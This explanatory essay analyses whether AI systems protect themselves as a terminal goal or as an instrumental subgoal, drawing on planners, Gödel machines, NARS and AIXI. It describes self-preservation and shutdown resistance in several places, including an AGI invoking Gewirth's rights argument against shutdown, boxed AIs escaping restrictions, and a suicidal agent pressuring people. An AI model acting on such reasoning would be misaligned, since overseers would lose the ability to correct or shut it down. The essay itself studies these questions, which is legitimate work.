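# Self-Preservation in the Design of AI Goal Systems: A Top-Level Goal or a Subgoal

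## Goals, subgoals and what it means to preserve oneself

Self-preservation in an artificial agent is behaviour that keeps the agent working and intact. An AI system can come to protect itself in two ways. Its designers can make survival one of its goals, or they can give it other goals and leave it to work out that it can't achieve them if it is broken. The two designs may behave alike in ordinary conditions. But when survival no longer helps the system achieve its other goals, only a system designed to value survival for its own sake still has a reason to protect itself.

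A June 2008 exchange on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, contains much of the problem. The thread was about why an AI kept in a "box" (some restriction on what it may do) would want to get out. Stathis Papaioannou had noticed that whenever someone proposed telling an AI to do X under restriction Y, others replied that a clever AI would find a way to do X without Y. He asked what makes Y less important than X. If people instruct an AI to preserve its own integrity while ensuring that no humans are hurt, why should it look for a way around the second instruction rather than the first?

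Another contributor, Tim Freeman (2008), in *Evolutionary Explanation*, replied that it depends on what "restriction" means. The definition he thought workable treats a restriction as an undesirable state. The designers give a positive value to whatever counts as preserving integrity and a negative value to humans being hurt, scale the two, and add them up:

U = a·I − b·H

Here I measures how far the AI's integrity survives, H measures harm to humans, and a and b are the scaling factors. The two clauses have equal standing in this sum, rather than one being the goal and the other a restriction on it. If b is large compared with a, the AI gives up its integrity to spare a person, and if b is small it does the reverse. So Papaioannou was right that the wording "do X with restriction Y" gives Y no lower rank. Freeman used the word "somehow" for the scaling, which leaves the designers with the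 hard part of choosing a and b.

He also considered a stricter reading, in which a restriction forbids the AI to cause the bad thing either directly or indirectly. He thought this fails because everything indirectly causes everything else a little. For example, an AI that books a taxi puts one more car on the road, which very slightly raises the chance that a car hits somebody. The strict reading would therefore forbid booking the taxi and, it seems, almost any other action.

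Papaioannou's concern about this pattern has some basis. A few months earlier, Stephen Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that intelligent systems will find ways round careless internal restrictions. This is easiest to see when the restriction is not part of what the system is trying to maximise. If a rule blocks one route to a high score but the harm doesn't affect the score, the system still has reason to take another high-scoring route that does the same harm. In Freeman's sum, the harm lowers the score whichever route leads to it, provided the designers have described the harm correctly. A commenter on *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, a later forum discussion, pointed out that safeguards can also be part of the utility function, giving the example of an AI that disbelieves any calculated utility above some threshold and asks humans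 about it.

Freeman wrote in a closing aside that an AI with any long-term goals will want to preserve its own integrity in order to preserve those goals, so integrity is "not something you'd really need to put in there explicitly". The case against a separate survival goal starts from this argument. The argument is rather compressed, and to judge it one needs to know what kind of thing a goal is, how an agent gets from one goal to another, and what "integrity" refers to.

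### The parts of a goal system

An agent's goal system is the part that specifies its aims and how they determine its choices. In a car's satellite navigation, the goal system is the destination together with the instruction to prefer the fastest route. The map is not part of the goal system, so a better map can change the route without changing the destination. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) devoted a chapter to goal systems and treated many of the differences between human and machine psychology as design choices.

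An agent values a top-level goal for its own sake. Writers also call this a supergoal, final goal or terminal goal. The agent holds a subgoal, or instrumental goal, only because it expects the subgoal to serve another goal. For example, a woman might drive to the station to catch a train to visit her brother. If he calls to say he is already on his way to her, she no longer has a reason to go to the station, though she still wants to see him. The usual test for telling a subgoal from a top-level goal is to take away the purpose the goal serves and ask whether the agent still has a reason to pursue it.

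The same goal can be a top-level goal for one agent and a subgoal for another. In an online discussion in December 1998, one participant imagined an AI whose makers had given it the motive that painting things red is good, and doubted that it would ever care about becoming more intelligent. Clemmensen answered that an AI uses its intelligence to pursue its overriding goals, so more intelligence is an obvious subgoal of just about any other goal. He then asked why some researcher somewhere would not make "increase your intelligence" the overriding goal anyway. Both points apply to survival, which is useful for a great many purposes and which a designer could also make a top-level goal. An agent may even hold survival as both kinds of goal at once, just as people eat to stay alive and also because they like food.

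Goal systems differ in how they choose actions. A deductive goal system chooses them by proving, from stated premises, that they lead to its goals. For example, a traveller with a timetable might reason that the 9.10 train reaches the city at 10.00, the office is ten minutes' walk from the station, and the meeting starts at 10.30, so the 9.10 will get them there in time. This conclusion is only as reliable as its premises, which don't include breakdowns, so the chance of a breakdown doesn't affect the decision. If the 8.40 would also provably arrive in time, the proof gives no reason to prefer either train.

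A utility-based goal system assigns numerical values to outcomes and chooses the action with the highest expected value, found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella might count getting wet as −10 and carrying the umbrella as −2. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected value of 0.3 × −10 = −3, so taking it, at −2, is better. If the chance is 10 per cent, leaving it at home has an expected value of −1 and is the better choice. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) introduced the utility function with the example of a system that has to weigh chess against checkers. A system with two goals needs a rate at which to trade one for the other. He meant his conclusions to cover theorem provers as well, and he argues in his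 paper that self-improving systems will tend to restate whatever goals they have as utility functions. If that is right, a deductive design may be only a stage for some systems.

Neither design will protect an agent that lacks a self-model, which is a representation of its own hardware and program as things in the world that can be damaged. A driver used to a small car might hire a van 2.6 metres tall, read and understand the sign on a 2.1-metre height barrier, and still hit the barrier because he has forgotten how tall his vehicle is. Similarly, an agent could know that fire destroys circuits, and know where the fire is, without concluding that walking into it would end its own work. Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to have a drive to model their own operation, which would give them a self-model eventually, though an agent could be destroyed before that happened.

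"Drive" is his word for a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) accepted most of the underlying idea but disliked the word, because it suggests an urge like those people feel and sometimes resist. He observed that nobody says a typical human has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so serves many human ends. The same caution applies to "want" and "value." When writers on goal systems apply these words to a machine, they need only mean that it ranks its options in a certain way.

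### Three questions about survival

People who argue over whether an AI "has a survival goal" are often arguing about different things. One may be asking whether the agent values survival for its own sake or only as a means. Another may be asking whether the designers wrote the goal in or the agent worked it out. A third may be asking how much the agent will give up to survive. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

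A goal can be a subgoal even if the designers wrote it in rather than leaving the system to derive it. Suppose the makers of a robot lawnmower write in the goal of returning to the charger when the battery falls below 15 per cent, and record it in the goal system as a subgoal of mowing. The mower does not have to work out that it needs a charged battery to mow, but charging is still only a means to mowing. If the owner paves over the lawn and leaves nothing to mow, the charging goal lapses along with the mowing goal.

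An agent can also value survival for its own sake without a designer having written that goal in. Natural selection gave animals a fear of death that doesn't depend on working out what survival is good for. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that selection among AI systems will give them similar instinctive drives. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that the argument is not compelling as it stands, since evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. Whoever is right about the forecast, a goal need not be either written in or worked out, because it can also arise from a process that nobody directed at it. *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, a popular article from Human Progress, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" for the instrumental explanation and keeps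 the evolutionary one separate.

Two kinds of self-preservation are common: built-in, where a system protects itself because its designers gave survival value of its own, and derived, where it does so only because, and only as far as, this serves other goals. The mower's charging rule is derived in every way that matters for its behaviour, even though a programmer wrote it.

Self-preservation is not necessarily stronger when it is built in as a top-level goal than when it arises as a subgoal. Suppose, for example, that a courier robot gets 100 points for delivering a parcel and 1 point for being intact at the end of the day. It has one last parcel to deliver, and the only way to the customer is a bridge that will hold on the way out but has a 50 per cent chance of wrecking the robot on the way back. Crossing is worth an expected 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 100.5 points and staying put is worth 1, so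 the robot crosses, even though it values its survival for its own sake.

Now take a robot that gets no points at all for survival and has 1,000 parcels to deliver at 100 points each, of which only today's lies across the bridge. Crossing is worth 100 + 0.5 × 99,900 = 50,050 points. Skipping today's parcel leaves 99,900. This robot refuses to cross, and it would go on refusing until the chance of a wreck fell to about one in a thousand. Its self-preservation is wholly derived and far heavier than the first robot's, because so much depends on its being there tomorrow. (Designers can also rank goals so strictly that a lower one does nothing except break exact ties on the higher ones. A survival goal at the bottom of such a ranking would have value of its own and almost never affect a choice.)

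### What there is to preserve

Papaioannou's "integrity" could refer to at least four things. The first is the hardware, meaning the chips and any arms or wheels. The second is the running program, meaning the process now executing on that hardware and what it holds in working memory. The third is a stored copy, if there is one, from which people or other programs could start the agent again. The fourth is the content of the agent's goals. These are easy to separate in software, but in a human being the first two have always gone together, the third does not exist, and few people worry about losing the fourth.

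An AI that protects itself could be protecting its running program, its hardware, its stored copy or its goals. Switching it off stops the running program but leaves the hardware and the stored copy intact, with the goals still in the file. An agent that protected only its hardware would have no reason to object to being switched off, though it might object strongly to hardware damage. So a prediction that an AI will "protect itself" implies very little about shutdown unless we know which of the four it protects.

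An agent may give up the hardware it runs on to keep its process running. For example, a program that forecasts floods can move from a failing server to a working one. Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies and make exact copies of themselves, and he concludes that preserving a particular physical object need not matter much to them as a means to their goals.

A process may in turn be expendable when there is a copy. Suppose a rescue robot sends a full copy of itself to its base at noon and enters a burning building at one o'clock. If the roof collapses, the robot loses its body and an hour of memory. Whether that hour matters depends on what the robot learned in it. If it had just found out where the survivors were, it would have good reason to transmit again before going further in. Some agents might instead have reason to give up their copies and keep only the running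 process. An agent whose task is to keep a secret might delete every stored copy of itself, because a thief could take a copy away and question it.

An agent can give up all three and keep its goals. In *trade or merge?*, posted to the same mailing list in July 2008, Dai (2008) compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two corporations. If the corporations trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each lacks information the other has. Merging avoids some of these costs but makes it harder to keep managers working for the owners. Dai thought that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could do it by creating a third AI to take over from both. Neither original program would need to run again. Their goals would continue, presumably as some compromise between the two sets, and an agent that cared only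 about its goals could consider the merger worthwhile.

Freeman wrote in an aside that the AI will preserve its integrity in order to preserve its goals. This gives it reason to protect its hardware, process and copies only as far as its goals depend on them. Bostrom claims, more cautiously, that under a fairly wide range of conditions, agents that place no final value on survival would still care about it "to some degree", because an agent that survives can often advance its goals. He thinks preserving the content of final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, since a future agent with different goals would pursue those instead. Omohundro likewise treats protecting the utility function and protecting oneself from harm as separate drives.

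Even the goals are sometimes worth giving up. An agent may miss out on a profitable deal because its partners cannot trust it to keep its side. Bostrom suggests that it could adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a new final goal and let the partners inspect the change. He also describes an agent that discards part of its utility function because that part takes more resources to store than it is ever likely to be worth. The agent's hardware is unchanged and its program keeps running.

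## How a deductive goal system treats its own hardware

A deductive goal system protects its hardware only if its premises connect the hardware to one of its goals. The simplest example is a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that provably achieves a given goal, often by reasoning backwards from the goal.

STRIPS, an early planner, made plans for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes from room to room. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains that STRIPS represents each action by the conditions it needs, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the proof fails, it looks for an action whose effects would let the proof continue, and the conditions of that action become a new subgoal. It then tries to prove the subgoal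 in the same way, until it reaches conditions that already hold. For example, if the robot is in room 1 and the goal is to bring in a box from room 2, the robot has to push the box through the door. To do that it has to be in room 2, and to get there it has to go through the door from room 1. The plan is therefore to go through the door and push the box back.

A textbook section, *Regression Planning*, gives the backward step as a formula:

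new subgoal = conditions of the action ∪ (old goal − effects of the action)

The sign ∪ joins two sets of conditions, and the minus sign removes those that the action brings about. So just before the action, its preconditions must hold, and so must every part of the goal that the action won't achieve. The action also must not undo any part of the goal. If the goal is for a robot to be holding coffee in the office, the robot's last action can't be to pick up the coffee, because it can only do that in the coffee shop.

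### A parcel and a storm

Suppose that at 9.00 a courier robot has a parcel for a customer who gets home at 11.00. A storm will arrive at 10.00. The robot's only goal is "parcel delivered", and its planner has these premises:

- The action "deliver" requires "customer home" and "robot working".
- The customer is home from 11.00.
- The storm ends "robot working" unless the robot is in a shelter.
- The action "enter shelter" requires "robot working".
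- The robot is working at 9.00.

The planner then reasons as follows:

1. "Parcel delivered" is not yet true, and "deliver" would make it true.
2. "Deliver" requires "customer home" and "robot working", so both become subgoals. The customer will be home at 11.00 whatever the robot does.
3. The robot is working now, but the storm will end this before 11.00 unless the robot is in a shelter. So "in shelter at 10.00" becomes a subgoal too.
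4. "Enter shelter" achieves this. It requires "robot working" at 9.00, which already holds, so the search stops.

The plan is to enter the shelter, wait for the storm to pass and deliver the parcel. "Robot working" has become a subgoal, even though nobody assigned any value to the robot's survival.

STRIPS could not have done the third step, because it assumed that only the planned actions change anything. Later planners deal with such threats using causal links. *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* describes a causal link as a commitment about how the plan will meet a particular condition of a particular action. Here the link runs from the robot's working state at 9.00 to the delivery at 11.00, and the storm threatens to break it. When a threat depends on a condition, the planner can add the opposite of that condition as a goal, according to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers.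 The storm wrecks the robot if it is not in a shelter, so the planner adds the goal of being in one.

Once the robot has delivered the parcel, the subgoal lapses because no remaining action needs the robot to be working. If a second storm is due at noon, the goal doesn't require the planner to send the robot back to the shelter. The program that supervised the Stanford robot's plans worked in much the same way. For each stage of a plan, it stored the conditions that the rest of the plan needed. It checked these from the end of the plan backwards and halted if the goal already held. In the box example, the last set of conditions is that the object is a box and is in room 1. The robot is also in room 1 by then, but the supervisor doesn't check this because the goal doesn't depend on it. If a neighbour took our robot's parcel to the customer early, a supervisor of this kind would halt at once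 and leave the robot out in the ten o'clock storm.

If "robot working" is removed from the conditions of "deliver", the second step of the reasoning yields only "customer home". The storm will still end "robot working", but nothing in the plan depends on that, so the planner doesn't add the shelter. The new plan is to wait until 11.00 and deliver. The storm wrecks the robot and the parcel never arrives. The planner's proof that it would arrive was valid, but one of the premises was false. *Goal Regression*, a paper on the theory of these planners, bases them on conditionals of the form "if the agent does A in circumstances C, it will achieve G". A working robot belongs among the circumstances, and if the designers leave that condition out and no other premise implies it, the planner can't deduce it.

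Fikes and his colleagues list ten actions for STRIPS, with conditions such as a door being open or the robot being next to the box. None of the actions requires the robot to be in working order, so STRIPS could not have planned to keep it working. This omission was a reasonable simplification for a robot in seven rooms with a few boxes.

The condition that the robot keep working is also necessary only for a particular plan. If a second robot can take the parcel, the first may need to work only until it hands over the parcel at 9.05. Both plans provably deliver the parcel, and nothing in purely deductive planning favors the one that keeps the first robot safe.

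### Small risks and conflicting goals

The storm in the example was certain to wreck an unsheltered robot. Suppose instead that the chance is one in a thousand and that the shelter charges 10p. If the designers include the premise that the storm ends "robot working", the robot will pay 10p to shelter, and would pay £1,000 if it had the money. If they leave the premise out, it won't shelter even for free. They could write truthfully that the storm might wreck the robot, but then no plan that leaves the robot outside provably delivers the parcel. Perhaps no plan does, since the shelter's roof might fall in.

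Some planners avoid part of this problem by accepting any plan whose probability of success is above a threshold. With a threshold of 95 per cent, such a planner rejects a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success. But it has no basis for preferring a 99.9 per cent chance to a 96 per cent chance, or for deciding whether the improvement is worth 10p. The designers would have to specify how much a delivery is worth in money, and the system would then be calculating expected values.

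Deduction can settle some conflicts between goals by putting the actions in the right order. *Regression Planning* gives an example in which a robot has two goals, that Sam no longer wants coffee and that the robot has coffee. Giving Sam the coffee leaves the robot without any, so this can't be the last action. The robot has to give Sam one cup and then fetch another.

Other conflicts have no such solution. Suppose the customer is home only from 10.00 to 10.15, and the robot can survive the storm long enough to deliver the parcel but not to return. If "parcel delivered" is its only goal, the planner sends it out. If the designers add "robot working at noon" as a second goal, the planner can prove that no plan achieves both, but the proof doesn't show which to choose. The designers need a further rule, such as a ranking of the two goals or the weighted sum that Freeman proposed for integrity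 and harm to humans. So a separate survival goal can leave a purely deductive system with no plan when it would otherwise have had one.

### The Gödel machine

A system can use proofs and still take account of probabilities. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. In his standard example, utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

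u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here t is the present moment, T is the end of the machine's life, r is the reward at each step and E means the expected value. The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for better programs and for proofs that they are better. It switches to a new program when it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(carry on with the present program)

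If the machine carries on, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better program it might find later. A rewrite that brings a small gain now but prevents a larger one later fails this test.

The proofs start from axioms. The hardware axioms describe how each state of the machine follows from the previous one, and others describe the initial program, the environment, the rewards and the utility function. Together they give the machine a model of itself, from which it can deduce what would happen if it ran a program on its own hardware, including bounds on its expected lifetime.

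The formula includes the machine's lifetime as T, and Schmidhuber points out that this allows for actions that extend its expected lifespan. Suppose a machine earns 1 point an hour and will last another 100 hours in a damp room. A rewrite would make it move to a dry room, where it would last 120 hours in all, but it would lose 5 hours' earnings by moving. Moving is worth 115 points and staying is worth 100. The machine doesn't have to calculate these figures if it can prove which is larger. It derives its reason to protect its hardware from the points it expects to earn. Because the proof is about expected points, a small risk can justify a precaution that loses few points without justifying one that loses many.

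How much the machine protects itself depends on how it earns its reward. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden depots. Its reward is proportional to its lifetime, which ends after at most 100 years, or sooner if the tank runs dry or the robot falls off a cliff. He describes a longer expected lifetime as a by-product of maximising reward, but rewarding a robot for each hour it survives builds self-preservation into its goal.

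In another example, the machine has to prove or disprove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its reward is 1/t, where t is the time it takes. Staying intact helps it until it finishes, but afterwards it can earn no more reward. If continuing to run carries no penalty, no rewrite can improve on its current program, so a machine that requires a strict improvement carries on as it is. Schmidhuber also allows a version that accepts any rewrite it can prove is no worse. After finishing the task, that version could accept a rewrite that shuts it down.

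The machine's goal gives no special weight to its present program or hardware either. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. *2006* (2007), an overview of AI's history and prospects, describes even such rewrites as optimal by the machine's own utility function. A machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might also spend the first 10 building itself faster hardware. If it earned nothing in those years, this would increase its total reward as long as the new hardware raised its yearly reward by more than a ninth.

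The machine's main limitation is that it has to ignore improvements it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, a more common problem may be that a proof exists but takes too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, humans can't do much either. This isn't very convincing for self-protection, since people move computers out of damp basements without proving that it helps. However, the machine needs a proof only to rewrite its program. Its initial problem solver can be an ordinary learning program, which might learn from experience to avoid water.

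The machine also depends on its axioms being true. If they describe a processor that never fails and a lifetime that nothing can shorten, the machine can't prove that keeping the processor dry is worthwhile. The parcel planner has the same problem without its hardware premise. Schmidhuber accepts that any physical hardware makes errors, and he suggests a version in which theorems hold only with a certain probability.

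### Gewirth's argument and Kornai's guarantees

The parcel robot needs its hardware for a particular delivery. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that all agents must value the conditions of their own agency, whatever their purposes are. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, gives the main steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I therefore regard the purpose as good, by my own standard.
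3. I can't act for this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. Other agents have the same right, for the same reason.

The conclusion is a version of the Golden Rule: agents should respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own.

The first four steps resemble what the parcel planner does. Delivering and entering the shelter both require "robot working", and a planner would find that almost any other action does too. Kornai notes that Omohundro and Bostrom reached similar conclusions, but that Gewirth's claim is stronger, because he holds that freedom and well-being are necessary for action, not just useful. But they seem necessary only for an agent that still has something to do. A robot whose only purpose is to deliver one parcel doesn't need its freedom after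 the delivery. Gewirth had in mind agents more like people, who lose nearly all their possible purposes if somebody enslaves them.

The step most open to objection is the one from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player may need her queen to win, but her opponent has no duty to spare it. Gewirth and his defenders have replies, and Kornai thinks the argument deserves a serious check. He quotes the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who was sure that Gewirth's central thesis was wrong and thought the task was to find out where. If Nielsen is correct and the error is in this step, the first four steps could still be sound. An agent would then have a reason to protect itself, even though other agents would have no duty to let it.

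Kornai wants to use Gewirth's full argument to protect people from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as humans across most tasks. He observes that deduction can set limits on such systems even if nobody knows their utility functions. For example, no AGI can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals. He proposes turning the argument into a formal proof that a computer can check, so that any AGI able to follow it would have to accept that it should respect people's freedom and well-being.

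Formalising Gewirth's argument would be a lot of work. Two people took two weeks to produce a computer-checked proof of the first Sylow theorem, a basic result about finite groups. A much harder theorem about groups took 15 people, many of them part-time, six years and about 170,000 lines of code. The argument takes up 380 pages of ordinary prose, which is harder to formalise than mathematics.

The main objection to the plan is that proving what an agent ought to do doesn't stop it from doing something else. An AGI can't square the circle because that is impossible, but even if Gewirth is right that an AGI contradicts itself by harming people, it can still harm them. Kornai concedes that contradicting oneself is only mildly painful and that people do it all the time. He also worries that an AGI might not recognise humans as agents at all. He proposes looking for a second theorem, which would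 show that any system of reasoning more powerful than the one used in the proof must also prove Gewirth's principle. AGIs that respect the principle would then have an advantage and could restrain the others. He calls these remarks speculative, and in 2014 he had neither proof.

Under Gewirth's argument, an AGI that counts as an agent also has the same rights as people. An AGI that accepted the argument might conclude that people should respect its freedom and well-being, and object to shutdown on those grounds. Kornai's proposal could therefore give an AGI reasons not to harm people but also strengthen its case for protecting itself.

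### When a derived goal outlives its source

The parcel planner dropped "robot working" after the delivery because no remaining action needed it. A planner can only drop a subgoal this way if it keeps a record of what each subgoal is for. Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS doesn't keep such a record permanently. Wang designed it to work with too little knowledge and too few resources, so its beliefs summarise experience and may prove wrong.

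*The self-organization of goals* distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from derived goals, which the system works out itself. NARS derives goal B from goal A when it believes that achieving B will help to achieve A to some extent. It first uses B to adjust an event's desire-value, a number that measures how desirable the event is given all the goals the system has considered so far. NARS pursues only events with high enough desire-values, and when two goals conflict, it pursues the one with the higher desire-value. Unlike the parcel planner, NARS can therefore treat survival as more or less desirable and has a rule for settling conflicts.

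After deriving a goal, NARS processes it independently of the goal it came from. A means can then become an end in itself, and pursuing it may no longer help the original goal or may even hinder it. Wang calls this "goal alienation" and traces the idea to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1937 about motives that become independent of their origins. Wang's examples include art and games, which people may first have taken up for some practical purpose and now do for fun.

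If the courier robot ran on NARS, it might derive the goal of staying out of storms from the goal of delivering its parcel. The derived goal could remain after the delivery, so the robot might shelter from another storm that evening with nothing to deliver, or even after its owner had retired it. It would then act as though survival had value of its own, rather than as a means to a delivery. The derived goal might not last, because NARS also removes low-priority goals to save resources.

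Wang gives two main reasons for letting derived goals become independent. Tracking the origin of every goal would take too much memory and time, and a derived goal may be useful again after the original goal has gone, as sheltering would be if another parcel arrived the next morning. He thinks banning goal alienation would mean banning intelligence, because a system that derived only goals it could prove consistent with its original ones would be no more intelligent than a conventional computer that does literally what its users ask.

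That conclusion seems too strong. Keeping a record for thousands of minor goals may be impractical, but a designer could keep one for a few important goals such as survival. The robot could then check whether it still had anything to deliver before doing something costly to protect itself. Yudkowsky's rule that subgoals should stay dependent on their parent goals calls for this kind of design. Wang's other point is harder to answer. Even if the system remembers why it has a subgoal, the belief behind the subgoal may be false, and achieving the subgoal may make the original goal impossible. For example, the courier robot might shelter in a depot so that it can deliver its parcel, and find at 11.00 that somebody has locked the door.

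## How a utility-maximising system treats its own hardware

A utility-maximising courier robot could consider the risk of being locked in before it entered a depot to shelter from a storm. It would compare the deliveries it might lose by sheltering with those it might lose by staying in the storm, and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. It needs no separate rule about when to protect its hardware, because that depends on the deliveries it has left to make.

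### When protection pays

Suppose a courier robot still has parcels to deliver that are worth V points in all, and it gets no points for surviving. A storm will wreck it with probability p before it delivers any of them. It can remove this risk by sheltering, which costs c points in late deliveries. Its options are worth:

shelter: V − c

carry on: (1 − p)V

Sheltering is better when V − c > (1 − p)V, which simplifies to

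pV > c

So the robot protects itself when its expected loss from staying out is greater than what it loses by sheltering. Take p = 0.1 and c = 4. With 100 points of work left, the expected loss from staying out is 10 points and sheltering loses 4, so the robot shelters. With 30 points left, the expected loss is only 3, so it carries on. The break-even point is 40 points of remaining work. If each parcel is worth 2 points and the robot starts the day with 50 parcels, it will shelter from a morning storm but not from the same storm once fewer than 20 parcels are left. Its self-preservation weakens gradually as the work runs out, whereas the parcel planner kept its subgoal at full strength until the delivery and then dropped it.

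The same condition applies to small risks and to partial protection. When V is 100 and the chance of a wreck is one in a thousand, shelter is worth up to 0.1 points to the robot. With the same V, a tarpaulin that cuts the chance from 10 per cent to 4 per cent is worth up to 6 points.

So far, a wreck has meant that nobody delivers the parcels. If a replacement would do a share r of the work, carrying on is worth (1 − p)V + prV, and the condition becomes

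p(1 − r)V > c

At V = 100 and r = 0.8, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2 points. That is less than the 4 points the robot would lose by sheltering, so it stops protecting itself. Its goal and the storm are the same as before, but there is now a spare robot in the garage. An owner can therefore make a robot more or less careful of itself without changing its goals. If the replacement would do the job better, say with r = 1.2, the robot wouldn't shelter even if it lost no points by doing so, and would do best to hand over the parcels straight away.

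The condition isn't specific to parcels, so any other goal with enough value still to gain would have the same effect, though this doesn't show how many goals are like that. A bonus for survival, by contrast, would add a term that doesn't shrink as the work runs out. The condition assumes that a wrecked robot scores nothing further and that continuing to work would raise its score. If either assumption fails, the robot may behave very differently.

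### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) examines these assumptions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a model of general intelligence. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those produced by shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could carry out the whole calculation, so AIXI can be studied in theory but not built.

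Some of those programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can identify all the ones that will. As a result, the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.5 to seeing a light on and 0.4 to seeing it off, which leaves 0.1 unaccounted for. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate that it is about to die:

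chance of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all possible next percepts)

Mathematically, the agent is a rule that takes the history so far, ending with the latest percept, and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again.

A more familiar way to model death is as a state that the agent can't leave, in which it receives the same percept and the same reward forever. Martin and colleagues proved that the two models give every plan the same value if the reward in the death state is zero. The value of a plan is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, and adding zeros forever gives the same total as ending the sum when the percepts stop. So AIXI behaves as though death has a reward of zero, although nobody specified that value.

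Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a small example. At every step an agent chooses between a safe action that pays 1 and a risky action that pays 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before it pays. Rewards count for a half at the first step, a quarter at the next and so on. The values are:

always safe: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

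always risky: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The agent chooses the safe action. If the risky action gave a reward of 4, its value would be 4/3 and the agent would choose it every time, even though the agent would very probably be dead within a few steps. So an agent will risk death for a high enough reward, even if death is the worst possible outcome for it.

Death, which counts as zero reward, is the worst outcome for an agent only if its rewards are positive. Martin and colleagues proved that when rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment won't take an action certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has positive value. When all rewards are negative, the agent will take such an action as soon as one is available, because zero is then the best it can get.

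Suppose a robot has ten hours left and earns 0.8 points an hour for delivering parcels or 0.6 for sweeping floors. Delivering is worth 8 points, sweeping 6 and dying 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every hourly reward, delivering is worth −2, sweeping −4 and dying still 0. The robot still prefers delivering to sweeping, but now prefers death to both. Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't affect an agent's choices, because it changes all the options equally. Here it changes only the rewards the agent receives while alive. A designer could easily make this mistake without having heard of AIXI, for instance by deducting a point for every hour a parcel is late and ending the count if the robot breaks. Designers can avoid it by including the death state explicitly in the model and choosing its reward.

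Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was able to, rather than keep improving itself until it was dangerous. The designers wouldn't have to define a forbidden action and then stop a clever agent from getting around the definition. But Martin and colleagues concede that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous, and that a safe way for it to die would be hard to design. An agent that couldn't yet destroy itself might also try to get people to do it, perhaps by making itself a nuisance.

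It isn't clear that the missing probability should count as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match an agent's real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor. They suggest treating the gap as ignorance about what comes next, and they examine an agent that assumes the worst about it. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is a string of zeros, so the agent acts as it would if the gap meant death. But in their example the lowest reward is 1, so even the worst case gives 1 per step. The risky action that gives 2 then has a value of 4/3, and the agent should take it.

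*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another way of counting, in which a future that ends in the agent's death adds nothing to a plan's value, even if the agent collected rewards before it died. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 0, however large the rewards, because the agent is bound to die eventually. The same 50 per cent risk therefore makes a plan worth 2/3, 4/3 or 0, depending on how the designers count futures that end in death, and this choice determines how cautious the agent is.

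### What an agent learns by surviving

The robot in the storm knew its chance of being wrecked. An agent usually has to estimate that chance from experience, which is a problem because it can experience only the occasions it survived.

Suppose a courier robot has to cross an old bridge every day. At first it thinks the bridge is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10 per cent chance of wrecking it on each crossing, so it estimates the risk of a crossing at 5 per cent. The robot is certain to survive ten crossings if the bridge is safe, but has only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance if the bridge is dangerous. After surviving ten crossings, it should therefore put the probability that the bridge is dangerous at 0.35/1.35, or 26 per cent, and the risk of the next crossing at 2.6 per cent. With 100 points of work left, it would have given up 4 points for a safe escort on the first day,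 when the expected loss was 5 points, but not now that the expected loss is 2.6.

The robot has reasoned correctly. But suppose the actual risk of falling into the river is 10 per cent per crossing. Of 1,000 robots, about 350 would survive ten crossings, and each of them would estimate the risk at 2.6 per cent. Their estimate is too low because their experience doesn't include the falls that would have raised it.

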